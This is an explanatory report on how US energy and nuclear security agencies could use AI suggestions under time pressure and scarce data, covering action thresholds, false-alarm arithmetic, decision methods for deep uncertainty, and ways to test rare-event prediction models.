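# AI-assisted decisions under urgency and sparse data in energy and nuclear security agencies

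## Which decisions these agencies make, how fast, and on what data

Government agencies that oversee power grids, oil reserves and nuclear weapons sometimes have only minutes or days to decide how to respond to an event with few precedents. On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the war with Iran began, the 32 member governments of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates the emergency oil stocks of consuming countries, agreed to release some of those stocks. They had met to discuss it the day before. The IEA (2026) counts this as the sixth coordinated release since its creation in 1974, after releases in 1991, 2005 and 2011 and two in 2022.

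Two difficulties in that decision recur in most of the others. One is the decision clock, which is the time between the first sign that somebody has to decide and the moment when it is too late to do so. The other is sparse data, which means too few past cases of an event to estimate directly how often a model will be wrong about it. Five earlier releases in 35 years give little to learn from, and sources differ on the number. According to KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil*, a public-radio report, the United States had drawn on its own reserve only four times through 2022, apparently because the reporter counted that year's two releases as one.

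AI looks attractive when decisions are urgent and data is sparse, because it works fast and can search more data than a team of analysts could read in a week. Officials welcome help when they have few precedents to go on, but the same shortage makes it hard to judge how good an AI suggestion (any output of an AI system meant to inform a decision) is. An official facing an oil crisis or a missile warning can't check the system's record on similar events, because too few have happened.

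### Who decides what

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) has duties in electricity, oil and nuclear weapons. It rarely decides alone, and it does not make the most serious decision.

In a power emergency, the quick decisions are made by grid operators, the companies and regional non-profit bodies that balance supply and demand from second to second. When supply runs short, they call on reserve plants, ask large customers to cut their use and, if that fails, disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. DOE acts more slowly, using Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency even if this breaks an environmental limit. Operators often ask for such an order before a storm or heatwave arrives.

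The IEA coordinates releases of oil stocks, but each government releases its own. In the United States, the president decides and DOE carries out the release from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil in underground salt caverns. According to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026), the United States expected to need about 120 days to deliver its share of the 2026 release. A decision can therefore take full effect long after the deadline for making it.

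The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, is responsible for the condition of US nuclear weapons, along with its three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Every year the laboratory directors report whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test. The United States conducted its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992, so the directors base their judgments on inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation.

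Neither DOE nor NNSA has a say in the use of nuclear weapons. Military commands monitor satellite and radar data, assess whether an attack is under way and inform the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch.

The table sets four of these decisions side by side.

| Decision | Decision clock | Past cases | Can anyone undo it? | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid emergency | Seconds to minutes in the control room; hours to days for a DOE order | Many small shortages; few large forced blackouts in any one region | Mostly: operators can reconnect customers, though the harm done meanwhile remains | The operator on shift; the energy secretary for a DOE order |
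| Oil release | Days (eleven from the start of the war in 2026) | Five earlier IEA releases | Partly: a government can buy oil back later, at whatever price then holds | The president for the United States; all IEA members for a joint release |
| Yearly weapons assessment | About a year, with a fixed date | About 30 yearly rounds, none with a nuclear test to check it | Yes: the next round can correct it, if somebody finds the error | The three laboratory directors; the energy and defense secretaries pass their reports to the president |
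| Response to a missile warning | Minutes: an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and detection and assessment use up part of that | No real nuclear missile attack; a handful of publicly known false alarms | No: nobody can recall a missile after launch | The president alone |

The thirty weapons assessments in the column of past cases are judgements that nobody later checked against a nuclear explosion, so a laboratory could have been slightly wrong in all of them without finding out. Every known alarm of a nuclear missile attack was false, so the record of missile warnings is useful for studying how warning systems raise false alarms, but it provides no direct evidence of how often they would miss a real attack.

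Some urgent decisions can be reversed and others cannot. A grid operator has minutes to decide whether to cut power but can restore it to most customers afterward, and so may reasonably act on a suggestion that is only fairly likely to be right. A president who receives a missile warning also has minutes, but cannot undo a launch. The laboratories have a year, and AI appeals to them because it lets scientists examine far more cases in that time than slow simulations would allow, not because they need it to meet a deadline.

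### Three shortages of data

An analyst who complains of too little data may mean that few events have occurred, that few measurements exist, or that the model leaves something out. It's worth finding out which, because the remedy for one problem won't fix the others.

Oil releases are too rare to test a predictive model well. Suppose a model had correctly predicted, yes or no, whether each of five releases would calm the market. Coin tosses would match that record about once in 32 attempts, so the perfect score would be weaker evidence than it looks. More accurate data, such as a better tanker count for 2005, would not help because there would still be only five crises. Analysts can use data from related events (a pipeline failure, a hurricane, a release by a single country), study other countries' records, rehearse on invented cases and give wide ranges instead of single numbers.

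Measurements can be scarce even when the objects to be measured are plentiful. Warheads sit in the stockpile for decades, but inspectors can take apart only a limited number, and much of the evidence from the testing years is on paper and film. With money and effort, agencies can reduce this scarcity by adding sensors, digitising old records and choosing the next measurement more carefully. The trade magazine POWER describes such a plan for DOE's nuclear research facilities, in which AI tools would schedule experiments and combine live readings with simulations to get as much information as possible from each costly test. The work is slow. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, acknowledged in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a huge effort still lies ahead before AI systems can use the datasets DOE has already collected,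 and that posting a dataset for download is not enough.

An omission from a model is harder to notice, because the model may still fit every past case. KIOS reported that Iraq and Kuwait had to shut down some oil fields in March 2026 because their storage tanks were full and no ship could take the oil away. A model that left out storage and counted only the barrels that could no longer pass through the Strait of Hormuz would get both the size and the length of the disruption wrong, since a closed field may take time to restart. More data on tanker traffic would make the model's estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The remedy is to have people who know the physical system look for what is missing, to compare the model with one that other people built on different assumptions, and to keep a margin for whatever both groups overlooked.

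These shortages can occur together. A power grid produces many measurements, but nearly all of them come from ordinary days. Missile warning has good sensors but no real attack to learn from, and a model of it can omit mundane events such as a training exercise leaking into the live system, as happened at the American warning centre in 1979. A supplier who responds to a concern about rare events by offering more sensor feeds therefore hasn't addressed it.

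The word "sparse" can obscure whether more data can be collected. In the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, officials hope for AI that can "learn from sparse, noisy data". That passage is about biotechnology, where a laboratory can usually get more data by running another experiment. Agencies can't use experiments to get more data on wars in the Gulf.

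### What the AI system hands over

AI suggestions come in five kinds. Most of the examples here are systems DOE plans to build or has begun to fund. Its inventory of AI uses is a better guide to what its staff already run.

- An alert flags something out of the ordinary. DOE wants AI to detect anomalies in the monitoring and accounting of nuclear materials, POWER reports, so that staff learn early of a quantity that does not add up.
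- A forecast gives the likelihood or size of something still to come, such as the water that will be available for producing energy.
- A fast simulation result stands in for a calculation that would take too long. Reactor designers can use one to compare many designs before they run the full physics on a few.
- A recommended action is a proposal to do a particular thing. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that DOE funds tools to support grid operators in real time; a tool of that type might propose which plant to start or which line to disconnect.
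- Written advice answers a question or drafts a document in words. For NNSA's weapons plants, DOE plans tools that digest safety requirements and draft safety analyses, with a log of each step for auditors.

These kinds of AI output differ in how easily people can check them afterwards. Staff can recount the material after an alert. Forecasters can wait for the outcome, and engineers can run the slow simulation on a sample of cases and compare the results. A recommended action is harder to check because once the operator has disconnected a line, nobody can see what would have happened had it stayed in service. The recommendation also contains a value judgement, since proposing to cut off a district requires some view of what an hour of electricity is worth to the people in it. Written advice may mix a fact, a forecast and a recommendation in one paragraph, all in the same confident tone,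 and the reader has to separate them before checking any of them.

Fast simulation results usually come from a surrogate model, which imitates a slow physical simulation. Engineers run the slow simulation many times with different inputs, then train the surrogate on the inputs and results until it can estimate results for new inputs. Its estimates can be wrong because the surrogate differs from the simulation or because the simulation differs from reality. Comparing the surrogate with the simulation measures only the first kind of error, and if the simulation omits a physical effect, the surrogate normally will too.

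Written advice usually comes from a language model, an AI system that learns from text and answers questions in words. How fluently it writes does not indicate how accurate it is. This matters because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Users may learn some caution by seeing repeated mistakes when events are common, but when events are rare, they may not see a serious mistake until their first real emergency.

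For alerts and forecasts, three further terms do much of the work:

- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster gives many different events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. Good calibration is not sufficient, because a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day can be well calibrated and still give no hint of which day is dangerous.
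- The base rate is how often an event occurs before anyone takes an alarm or other evidence into account. If it is low enough, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. A model that learned the daily rhythm of electricity demand before large data centres joined the grid may meet a different rhythm now.

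### The Genesis Mission

Much of DOE's current AI work belongs to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the energy secretary to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models, name at least 20 scientific and technological challenges within 60 days, and try to show the platform working on at least one of them within 270 days. DOE published 26 challenges in February 2026. POWER counts ten that concern nuclear systems, from commercial reactors and waste clean-up to weapons production. None of the 26 titles covers missile warning or the decision to launch.

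On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). DOE had selected the projects for negotiation and kept the right to withdraw before paying anything. By October the total had reached 297, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies a further $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other support.

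This is a research programme, and most of its targets concern the pace of research, construction and paperwork. DOE wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear plants and cut planning and documentation time at weapons facilities by more than half. It also wants to make some grid decisions up to 100 times faster, but these concern interconnection, the approval of new plants and large users that want to join the grid, which can take years. Faster interconnection studies do not give engineers a tool for decisions in the four minutes before a blackout.

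The order also contains no rule on when an official may act on an AI suggestion. The energy secretary must report to the president each year on the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships, but the report does not have to include how often the AI systems were wrong. An agency that wants to use a Genesis tool in an emergency will have to produce its own evidence of the tool's error rate.

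DOE has meanwhile changed its name for the technology. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", including on their websites. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Until Congress adopts a new definition, the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at every task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns that the two could be confused.

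The Department of Energy's public web page, *What is Super Intelligence?*, still describes systems that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", the same words the department used for AI in the earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In that version, the department also cautioned that such systems may produce "incorrect, unverifiable, and potentially harmful outputs".

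## Setting how sure one must be before acting

An official can make a mistake by acting on a false alarm or by ignoring a real one. How sure the official must be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and in simple cases this threshold is a single fraction.

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that an event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while taking the precaution costs C whether or not the event occurs. Acting therefore costs less on average when pL exceeds C, which means when p exceeds the action threshold, C/L.

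Meteorologists have used the rule for decades. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies it to choices such as whether a regional governor should evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. C is the cost of the evacuation, and L is the loss it would prevent. L includes human suffering, which the governor has to put a number on to calculate C/L. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold for acting is a 10% probability of that loss.

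### The threshold on a grid

Suppose an AI system warns a grid operator that the network may collapse within the hour. The operator can prevent this by disconnecting customers who would have used 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in that hour. If each undelivered MWh costs $10,000, disconnecting them costs $10 million. A blackout would cost $2 billion. Dividing $10 million by $2 billion gives a threshold of 0.5%, so the operator should disconnect them if the chance of a collapse is above 1 in 200.

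All these figures are illustrations except the $10,000, which is a real estimate of the value of lost load from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts* (Hansen, 2024) presented it as a low-end estimate of the harm when MISO orders a cut. Federal regulators approved it to replace the old figure of $3,500 (Cook, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*, 2025). MISO's own average across all customers was about $36,900 for a one-hour outage. The lower figure accounts for utilities often cutting off households first, since households lose less per MWh than businesses do.

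ERCOT's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) estimated a similar average for Texas, at $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage, with a 95% confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, commissioned the study from the consultancy Brattle, which surveyed 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses. The estimates ranged from $3,964 per MWh for households to $666,907 for small businesses, and the average fell to $10,435 for an eight-hour outage. Brattle cautioned against using its estimates for outages of one to three days directly in planning, because a long blackout does other kinds of damage to a community.

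### When nearly every alarm is false

The operator now needs p and can't get it from the alarm alone. Suppose a collapse threatens in 1 hour out of 10,000, or about once in 14 months. The AI system raises an alarm in 95% of the hours when a collapse threatens and in 1% of the hours when nothing is wrong.

Over a million hours, a collapse would threaten in 100, and the system would catch 95 of those. In the other 999,900 hours, it would raise 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms in total, 95 would be true, so the chance that any one alarm is true is about 0.94%.

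The same count works for any numbers. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, writes s for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. The share of hours with both a threat and an alarm is sH, and the share with a false alarm is (1 − s)F. The probability that an alarm is true is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

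p = sH / (sH + (1 − s)F)

Bayes' rule, applied to alarms, shows why "a 1% false-alarm rate" can mislead a buyer. The system in this case raises an alarm in 1% of quiet hours, yet 99% of its alarms are false.

Even so, the operator should cut. A 0.94% chance of losing $2 billion amounts to an average loss of $18.8 million, and the cut costs $10 million. The alarm raises the chance of a collapse from 0.01%, far below the 0.5% threshold, to nearly twice the threshold. An hour without an alarm lowers the chance to about 1 in 200,000.

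Under this rule, the system would raise about 88 alarms a year, or one every four days, and customers would experience more than a hundred power cuts for each collapse averted. In theory this saves money, but frequent outages tend to raise the cost of each one, according to Brattle's review of earlier research. People also stop heeding the warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied warnings that depend on the public's cooperation and found that, when false alarms make people stop complying, the best threshold is higher than C/L. This applies directly to an appeal to switch off air conditioners, and it may also apply to the operator on shift.

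Fear of ruin, by contrast, lowers the threshold for acting. Stephenson considered a hazard that strikes one day in 30 and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. A forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of quiet days, while one who wants to limit the damage in an unusually bad month should accept 23%. An agency that could absorb many small power cuts but not one huge blackout therefore has a reason to act at probabilities somewhat below C/L.

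### What would reverse the answer

The case for cutting rests on a margin of less than two to one, and several ordinary mistakes could wipe it out.

An understated false-alarm rate can lead an operator to act on alarms that should be ignored. By Stephenson's formula, acting on these alarms is worthwhile only if the system raises them in fewer than about 1.9% of quiet hours. At 2%, the chance that an alarm is true drops to 0.47% and the operator should ignore it. A rate that a supplier measured at 1% in mild weather may well be 2% in a cold snap. The limit also falls with the base rate. If collapses threatened a tenth as often, it would be about 0.19%.

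The base rate is harder to estimate. Cutting is no longer worthwhile if a collapse threatens less than about once in 18,900 hours. Ten years of records would contain about nine threats at the assumed rate and four or five at the break-even rate, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The threshold also depends on how the cut and the blackout are priced. If both are valued at the same price per MWh, the threshold stays at 0.5% whatever that price is, because a higher price makes the blackout more expensive too. At $10,000 per MWh, a $2 billion blackout means 200,000 MWh undelivered. At 0.94%, the operator should pay no more than $18.8 million to avoid that blackout. Applying the Texas value of $35,685 per MWh to the cut alone would put its cost above that limit, but applying it to both leaves the threshold at 0.5%. The threshold changes only when the prices differ, which they probably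 do, because a short outage costs more per MWh than a long one. With Brattle's one-hour value for the cut and its eight-hour value for the blackout, the threshold is 1.7%, which is above 0.94%, so the operator should leave the power on.

So far, the rule has also assumed that the precaution always works. If the cut prevented only half of the threatened collapses, spending $10 million on it would avert an average of $1 billion in losses when a collapse threatened. The threshold would double to 1%, just above the 0.94% probability of collapse after an alarm.

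### What ten more minutes are worth

Operators usually have options besides acting on an alarm or ignoring it. Suppose engineers can run a separate ten-minute check that confirms 90% of real threats and clears 90% of false alarms (these numbers are also invented). The chance of a collapse rises to 7.9% if the check confirms the alarm and falls to 0.1% if the check clears it. The 0.5% threshold lies between the two, so the result would decide what the operator does. A check that left the chance above 0.5% either way would be useless, because the operator would act regardless of the result.

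Cutting at once costs $10 million. If the delay does no harm, waiting for the check costs about $3 million on average, with $1.1 million from cuts that follow a confirmation and $1.9 million from real threats that the check wrongly clears. The information is therefore worth about $7 million.

The risk of waiting is that the collapse comes first. If one real collapse in ten would happen before the engineers finished, the delay adds $1.7 million, but waiting is still clearly the better choice until the proportion passes about 42%. This assumes that the engineers' check makes different mistakes from the AI system, but engineers who look at the same faulty sensor will confirm the same false alarm.

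An action that cannot be undone requires a higher probability, because nothing learned in the next ten minutes can change it. With the one-in-ten risk of delay, waiting costs about $1 million plus $387 million times p. A cut that must run its full hour costs $10 million, so it costs less than waiting only when p is above 2.3%, more than four times the original threshold.

If the operator can reconnect customers after ten minutes when the check clears the alarm, cutting first and checking afterwards costs about $2.5 million plus $207 million times p, which is less than the cost of waiting once p passes 0.8%. At 0.94%, the operator should therefore cut immediately if the cut is reversible and wait if it isn't. Here, ten minutes without power is assumed to cost a sixth as much as an hour. If short interruptions cost only 15% more than that, waiting would be the better choice.

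Waiting has this advantage only while it keeps both choices open. A blackout that starts during the check is also hard to undo, so the decision has to account for the risk of delay. The most extreme irreversible act is a nuclear launch in response to a missile warning that may be false.

### When nobody can state the probabilities

The main objection to this method is that its inputs are guesses. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. Calculating C/L to two decimal places then hides the fact that the result rests on a guess.

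The operator doesn't need to know p, only whether it is above or below the threshold. If every serious estimate fell between 2% and 20%, all above the threshold, the operator could cut the power without waiting for the experts to agree. But in the grid case the disagreement matters, because the plausible values of p fall on both sides of the threshold. If the base rate could be as low as half the assumed value or as high as double, and the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1% to 2%, p ranges from 0.24% to 1.9%.

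Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method that starts from plans instead of probabilities. Analysts test each plan in many scenarios, often thousands, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. When a plan fails, they find out what the failures have in common and try to fix the plan. DOE's laboratories do related work. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Decision Sciences*, the laboratory's analysts use scenarios to help energy investors find decisions that hold up across a range of futures.

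The table applies this to the invented grid with just four scenarios. Each entry is the average cost over 10,000 hours, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Figures as first assumed | False alarms in 2% of quiet hours | Threats four times rarer | Nine in ten real collapses come within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore alarms | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Cut for an hour at every alarm | 1,109 | 2,109 | 1,027 | 1,109 |
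| Wait, and cut if the check confirms | 569 | 669 | 217 | 1,930 |
| Cut, and reconnect if the check clears | 549 | 799 | 325 | 549 |

Suppose the agency can tolerate at most $1.2 billion. Cutting for an hour at every alarm exceeds that limit when the false-alarm rate is higher than the supplier claimed, and waiting exceeds it when collapses are fast. An analyst who saw only those two plans would look for a third that protects against fast collapses but costs little when the alarm is false. That search would lead to the plan in the last row, which stays within the limit in all four scenarios.

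Minimax regret is a more mechanical method. A plan's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that scenario. The analyst finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan with the smallest one. Here that is again the plan in the last row, whose largest regret is $130 million ($799 million against $669 million). Each of the other plans has a largest regret above $1.3 billion.

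Minimax regret can go badly wrong if the analyst applies it to one hour at a time. A needless cut has a regret of $10 million, while failing to cut before a collapse has a regret of $1.99 billion. The method therefore favours a cut in every hour of the year, whether or not the alarm sounds, at a cost of nearly $88 billion. Comparing standing plans avoids this absurd result, but the answer still depends heavily on which scenarios the analyst includes. Adding a scenario in which a failing sensor sets off the alarm in 12% of quiet hours changes the preferred plan from cutting first to waiting, however unlikely such a failure is.

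Robust decision making has its own weakness, because its results depend on a limit that someone must choose. With a limit of $700 million instead of $1.2 billion, the last plan and waiting each fail in one scenario, and the method no longer distinguishes between them. That choice can involve as much hidden judgement as guessing a probability.

The plain threshold is the better guide when an agency has good estimates and faces the same decision often, because its losses over many decisions will be close to the expected average. Robust decision making suits a rule that staff write months ahead, while they still have time to devise better plans. Minimax regret is more useful when the options are fixed and the scenarios are few and all believable, as may happen when ministers have a weekend to choose between two or three courses of action.

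None of these methods for deep uncertainty can be carried out in ten minutes, so the control room needs a rule worked out from their results beforehand. Robust decision making is well suited to producing one because it identifies the conditions under which a plan fails. For example, cutting first and reconnecting later stays under $1.2 billion until the false-alarm rate reaches about 3.6%. That rate means about six alarms a week, while the supplier's figures imply fewer than two. Because nearly all alarms are false, an operator can check for this rate by counting alarms, without waiting for a real collapse.

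## Testing a model for events that have hardly ever happened

An operator can learn how often a system raises false alarms by counting them, but that count doesn't show how often the system would miss a real collapse. The hypothetical system in the grid example caught 95% of threats. To show with 95% confidence that a real system does at least that well, an agency would have to watch it catch 59 threats without a miss. If a collapse threatens once in 10,000 hours, that would take about 67 years.

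Waiting for enough real events to test a model would take too long, so engineers test it first on past events, then on simulated ones, and finally add safeguards for conditions that neither covers. A pass at any stage supports a narrower conclusion than buyers tend to draw.

### Count the independent cases

Suppose a model has handled n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the rule when they report a run of more than 30 operations without complications.

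By this rule, showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. For small samples, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate. By that bound, a model that had given the right answer on all six IEA oil releases could have a failure rate as high as 39%.

Test cases have to be independent, but developers can easily cut one event into many cases that are not. *From Forecast to Action* (2025) describes a model that predicts power cuts during typhoons. Its developers had records of only four typhoons, which they divided into overlapping 12-hour samples. In one experiment, they used more than 232,000 of these samples to train and tune the model. They recognised the problem and tested the model on a typhoon left out of its training. But even if the model succeeded on all four typhoons, the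 upper bound on its failure rate would be 53%.

The same arithmetic applies to *OutageDiT* (2026), a larger outage model. Its national test includes 30 periods with major outages, taken from ten events. If the model got all 30 right, the bound would be 9.5% with the periods counted as 30 independent cases, but 26% with them counted as ten. The test forecasts start between mid-March and late May 2025, outside the Atlantic hurricane season, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well the model predicts outages from hurricanes.

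A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for cases like those tested. The bound is valid only if the team defined failure and stopped changing the model before seeing the results. If developers adjust the model after each miss until none remain, they have used their test cases as training data.

### Hold out whole events

Developers usually hide part of their data during training and test the model on it afterwards. They often choose the hidden rows at random, where a row might be one county on one day. If a storm crosses 100 counties and the developers hide a fifth of the rows, they train the model on about 80 of those counties and test it on the other 20. The model can score well by filling in the gaps between neighbouring counties, which is no use before a storm arrives.

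Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured how much this overstates a model's accuracy. They used 2018 to 2023 records from 13 US East Coast states and kept the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually many outages. They trained the same type of model each time but withheld from training either a random fifth of the rows, a whole state or a whole date. The table gives the average error, in customers without power per county per day.

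| Data given to the model | Random fifth hidden | Whole state hidden | Whole date hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed past weather (ERA5) | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| ERA5 and tree cover | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Weather patterns from Prithvi WxC, a large AI model | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

Errors on a new date were 49% to 95% higher than in the random test. The random test was also a poor guide to which model to choose, since the version built on Prithvi WxC had the smallest error on random rows but the largest on new dates.

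Essus and colleagues compared each model with a crude baseline that predicts the test set's own average for every county. On new dates, no model did meaningfully better than the baseline at predicting the number of customers without power. For the percentage of customers, the models beat it consistently only in hurricanes. The baseline is harder to beat than it sounds because it uses an average that nobody would know before the storm. A model that loses to it may still be useful, but the result gives an agency no reason to send repair crews where the model predicts outages.

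If a model does well on events left out of its training, its developers have evidence that it can handle another event of a type it has trained on. But they have only one independent case per event. Leaving out one date at a time also lets the model train on storms that came after the one used to test it. A stricter test would train it only on data from before that storm.

### Check the probabilities near the threshold

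An official who compares a model's probability with an action threshold needs that probability to be accurate near the threshold, which was 0.5% in the grid example. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) defines average calibration as requiring only that the mean forecast equal the overall rate of events, so forecasts that are too high on some days and too low on others can qualify. Strong calibration requires forecasts to match the rate of events at every level of probability.

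Analysts check a model's forecasts of about 0.5% by collecting them all and counting how many of the events happened. Five events in 1,000 such forecasts would match the predicted rate exactly, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.2%. To estimate the true rate to within a fifth of its value, they would need nearly 100 events, and therefore nearly 20,000 independent forecasts.

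Even when events are this scarce, analysts testing a model's calibration have to group cases by the forecast, never by the outcome. *EVEREST* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting solar flares, reports a calibration error of 0.0097 for 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 for 104 periods with one. Even a perfectly calibrated model could produce an error as large as the second. In the periods with flares, a flare followed every forecast, including the well-calibrated forecasts of 10%, so those forecasts look too low.

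Weather researchers have tested forecasting models on record heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts for 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the local maximum for that month and hour in 1979–2017. They then divided the number of records that occurred by the number the forecast probabilities implied, so a well-calibrated system would score 1. Three days ahead, the AI system WeatherNext 2 scored about 0.97. The European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting points, scored 1.48, which means it underestimated the probability of records. At various lead times, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in that ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

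An AI model can therefore be well calibrated for events outside the local record. But weather is an unusually favourable case, because a record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another where the model has plenty of data. A closure of the Strait of Hormuz has no such equivalent. The study also covers a single year, and one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points on the map.

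To help a model learn about rare events, developers often discard cases without an event so that events make up a larger share of the training data, but this can spoil the model's calibration. If they raise that share to half when the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, a model that fits the altered data perfectly will give a 99% probability to cases whose true probability is just under 1%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that discarding many common cases harms calibration far more than adding artificial rare ones. In every case measured, adjusting the probabilities afterwards on held-out data restored calibration to roughly its original level.

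### Add simulated cases

Engineers who have too few real events to test a model can simulate thousands more. If the model handles 10,000 independent simulated emergencies without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03%. That figure applies only to simulated emergencies, so the agency still has to find out how closely they resemble real ones.

Engineers can also build physical knowledge into the model. In ordinary training, a computer adjusts the model to reduce its errors on examples. Physics-informed training adds a penalty whenever the model's output breaks a known law, for example when the power entering a substation does not match the power leaving it plus losses. The computer then minimises

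error on the examples + λ × violation of the law,

where λ sets how heavily the law counts. Because the law also holds where there are no examples, it can improve the model's answers there.

An experiment by Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, suggests how much such a rule could add. They trained models on simulated buildings with glazing ratios of at most 25%, then had them predict the heating load at 40%. The correct average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Two models built from decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%, because such models give a constant answer beyond the range of their data. A Gaussian process, whose predictions return towards an average far from its data, predicted 21.9. A rule that more glazing means more heating would have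 excluded both answers, but it would not have shown whether the correct figure was 23 or 30.

Like any surrogate, the model can inherit errors from its simulator, and neither physical laws nor more simulation will expose them. If a grid simulator's engineers assumed that protective relays, which trigger the disconnection of faulty lines, always work, every further test on simulated cases will appear to confirm that assumption. The physics penalty won't help, because a relay can fail without violating any physical law. Weapons laboratories have the hardest version of this problem because they cannot stage the real event.

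Weather research gives some idea of how much the choice of test data matters. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) judged forecasts against two estimates of what the weather actually was. They re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset could reverse the models' ranking. A model trained on one of these datasets can inherit its errors, and a test against the same dataset will count those errors as correct. For 2022, they found that the European physics ensemble predicted too many extreme heat records, whereas Wessel and colleagues had found that it predicted too few. The two teams also used different grids and definitions of a record, so the difference in reference data may explain only part of the disagreement.

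Wessel and colleagues repeated their comparison using readings from weather stations and got the same result. An agency can similarly test its model on a simulator that another team built independently, and save its few real events for a final check.

### Make the model decline unfamiliar cases

Some emergencies will resemble nothing in the records or the simulations. The model should then abstain (give no answer), so it needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

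The simplest check flags any reading outside the range of the training data, such as a record high temperature. It misses unusual combinations of ordinary readings. To catch those, engineers can train a second model to distinguish current inputs from training inputs. If it can do so easily, the current inputs are unlike the training inputs. Engineers can also train several models on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, disagreement among five neural networks tended to rise with their errors, but not by enough. Under severe distribution shift, the networks' ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 60% of the time.

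One of the 12 methods in that study could abstain from predicting. On five datasets whose test cases lay entirely outside the training range, it correctly abstained on an average of 98% of cases. It still made predictions for a few cases about the strength of old concrete, and its 95% ranges contained the true value for only 67% of those.

Checking that a model's inputs stay within their usual range can miss a change in how those inputs relate to the quantity being estimated. Lawal and colleagues trained models to estimate carbon monoxide levels from a cheap air sensor on an Italian street, using readings from before December, and then tested them through the winter. For any one input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. But the cold season and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its signals related to the gas. A Gaussian process model's 95% ranges had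 been about right on earlier test data, but in each month from December to March they contained the true level only 69% to 74% of the time. Detecting this required comparison with a more accurate instrument.

Engineers can test a detector by leaving every example of one type of event out of its training data, then checking whether it flags events of that type as unfamiliar. A detector that passes could still miss other types.

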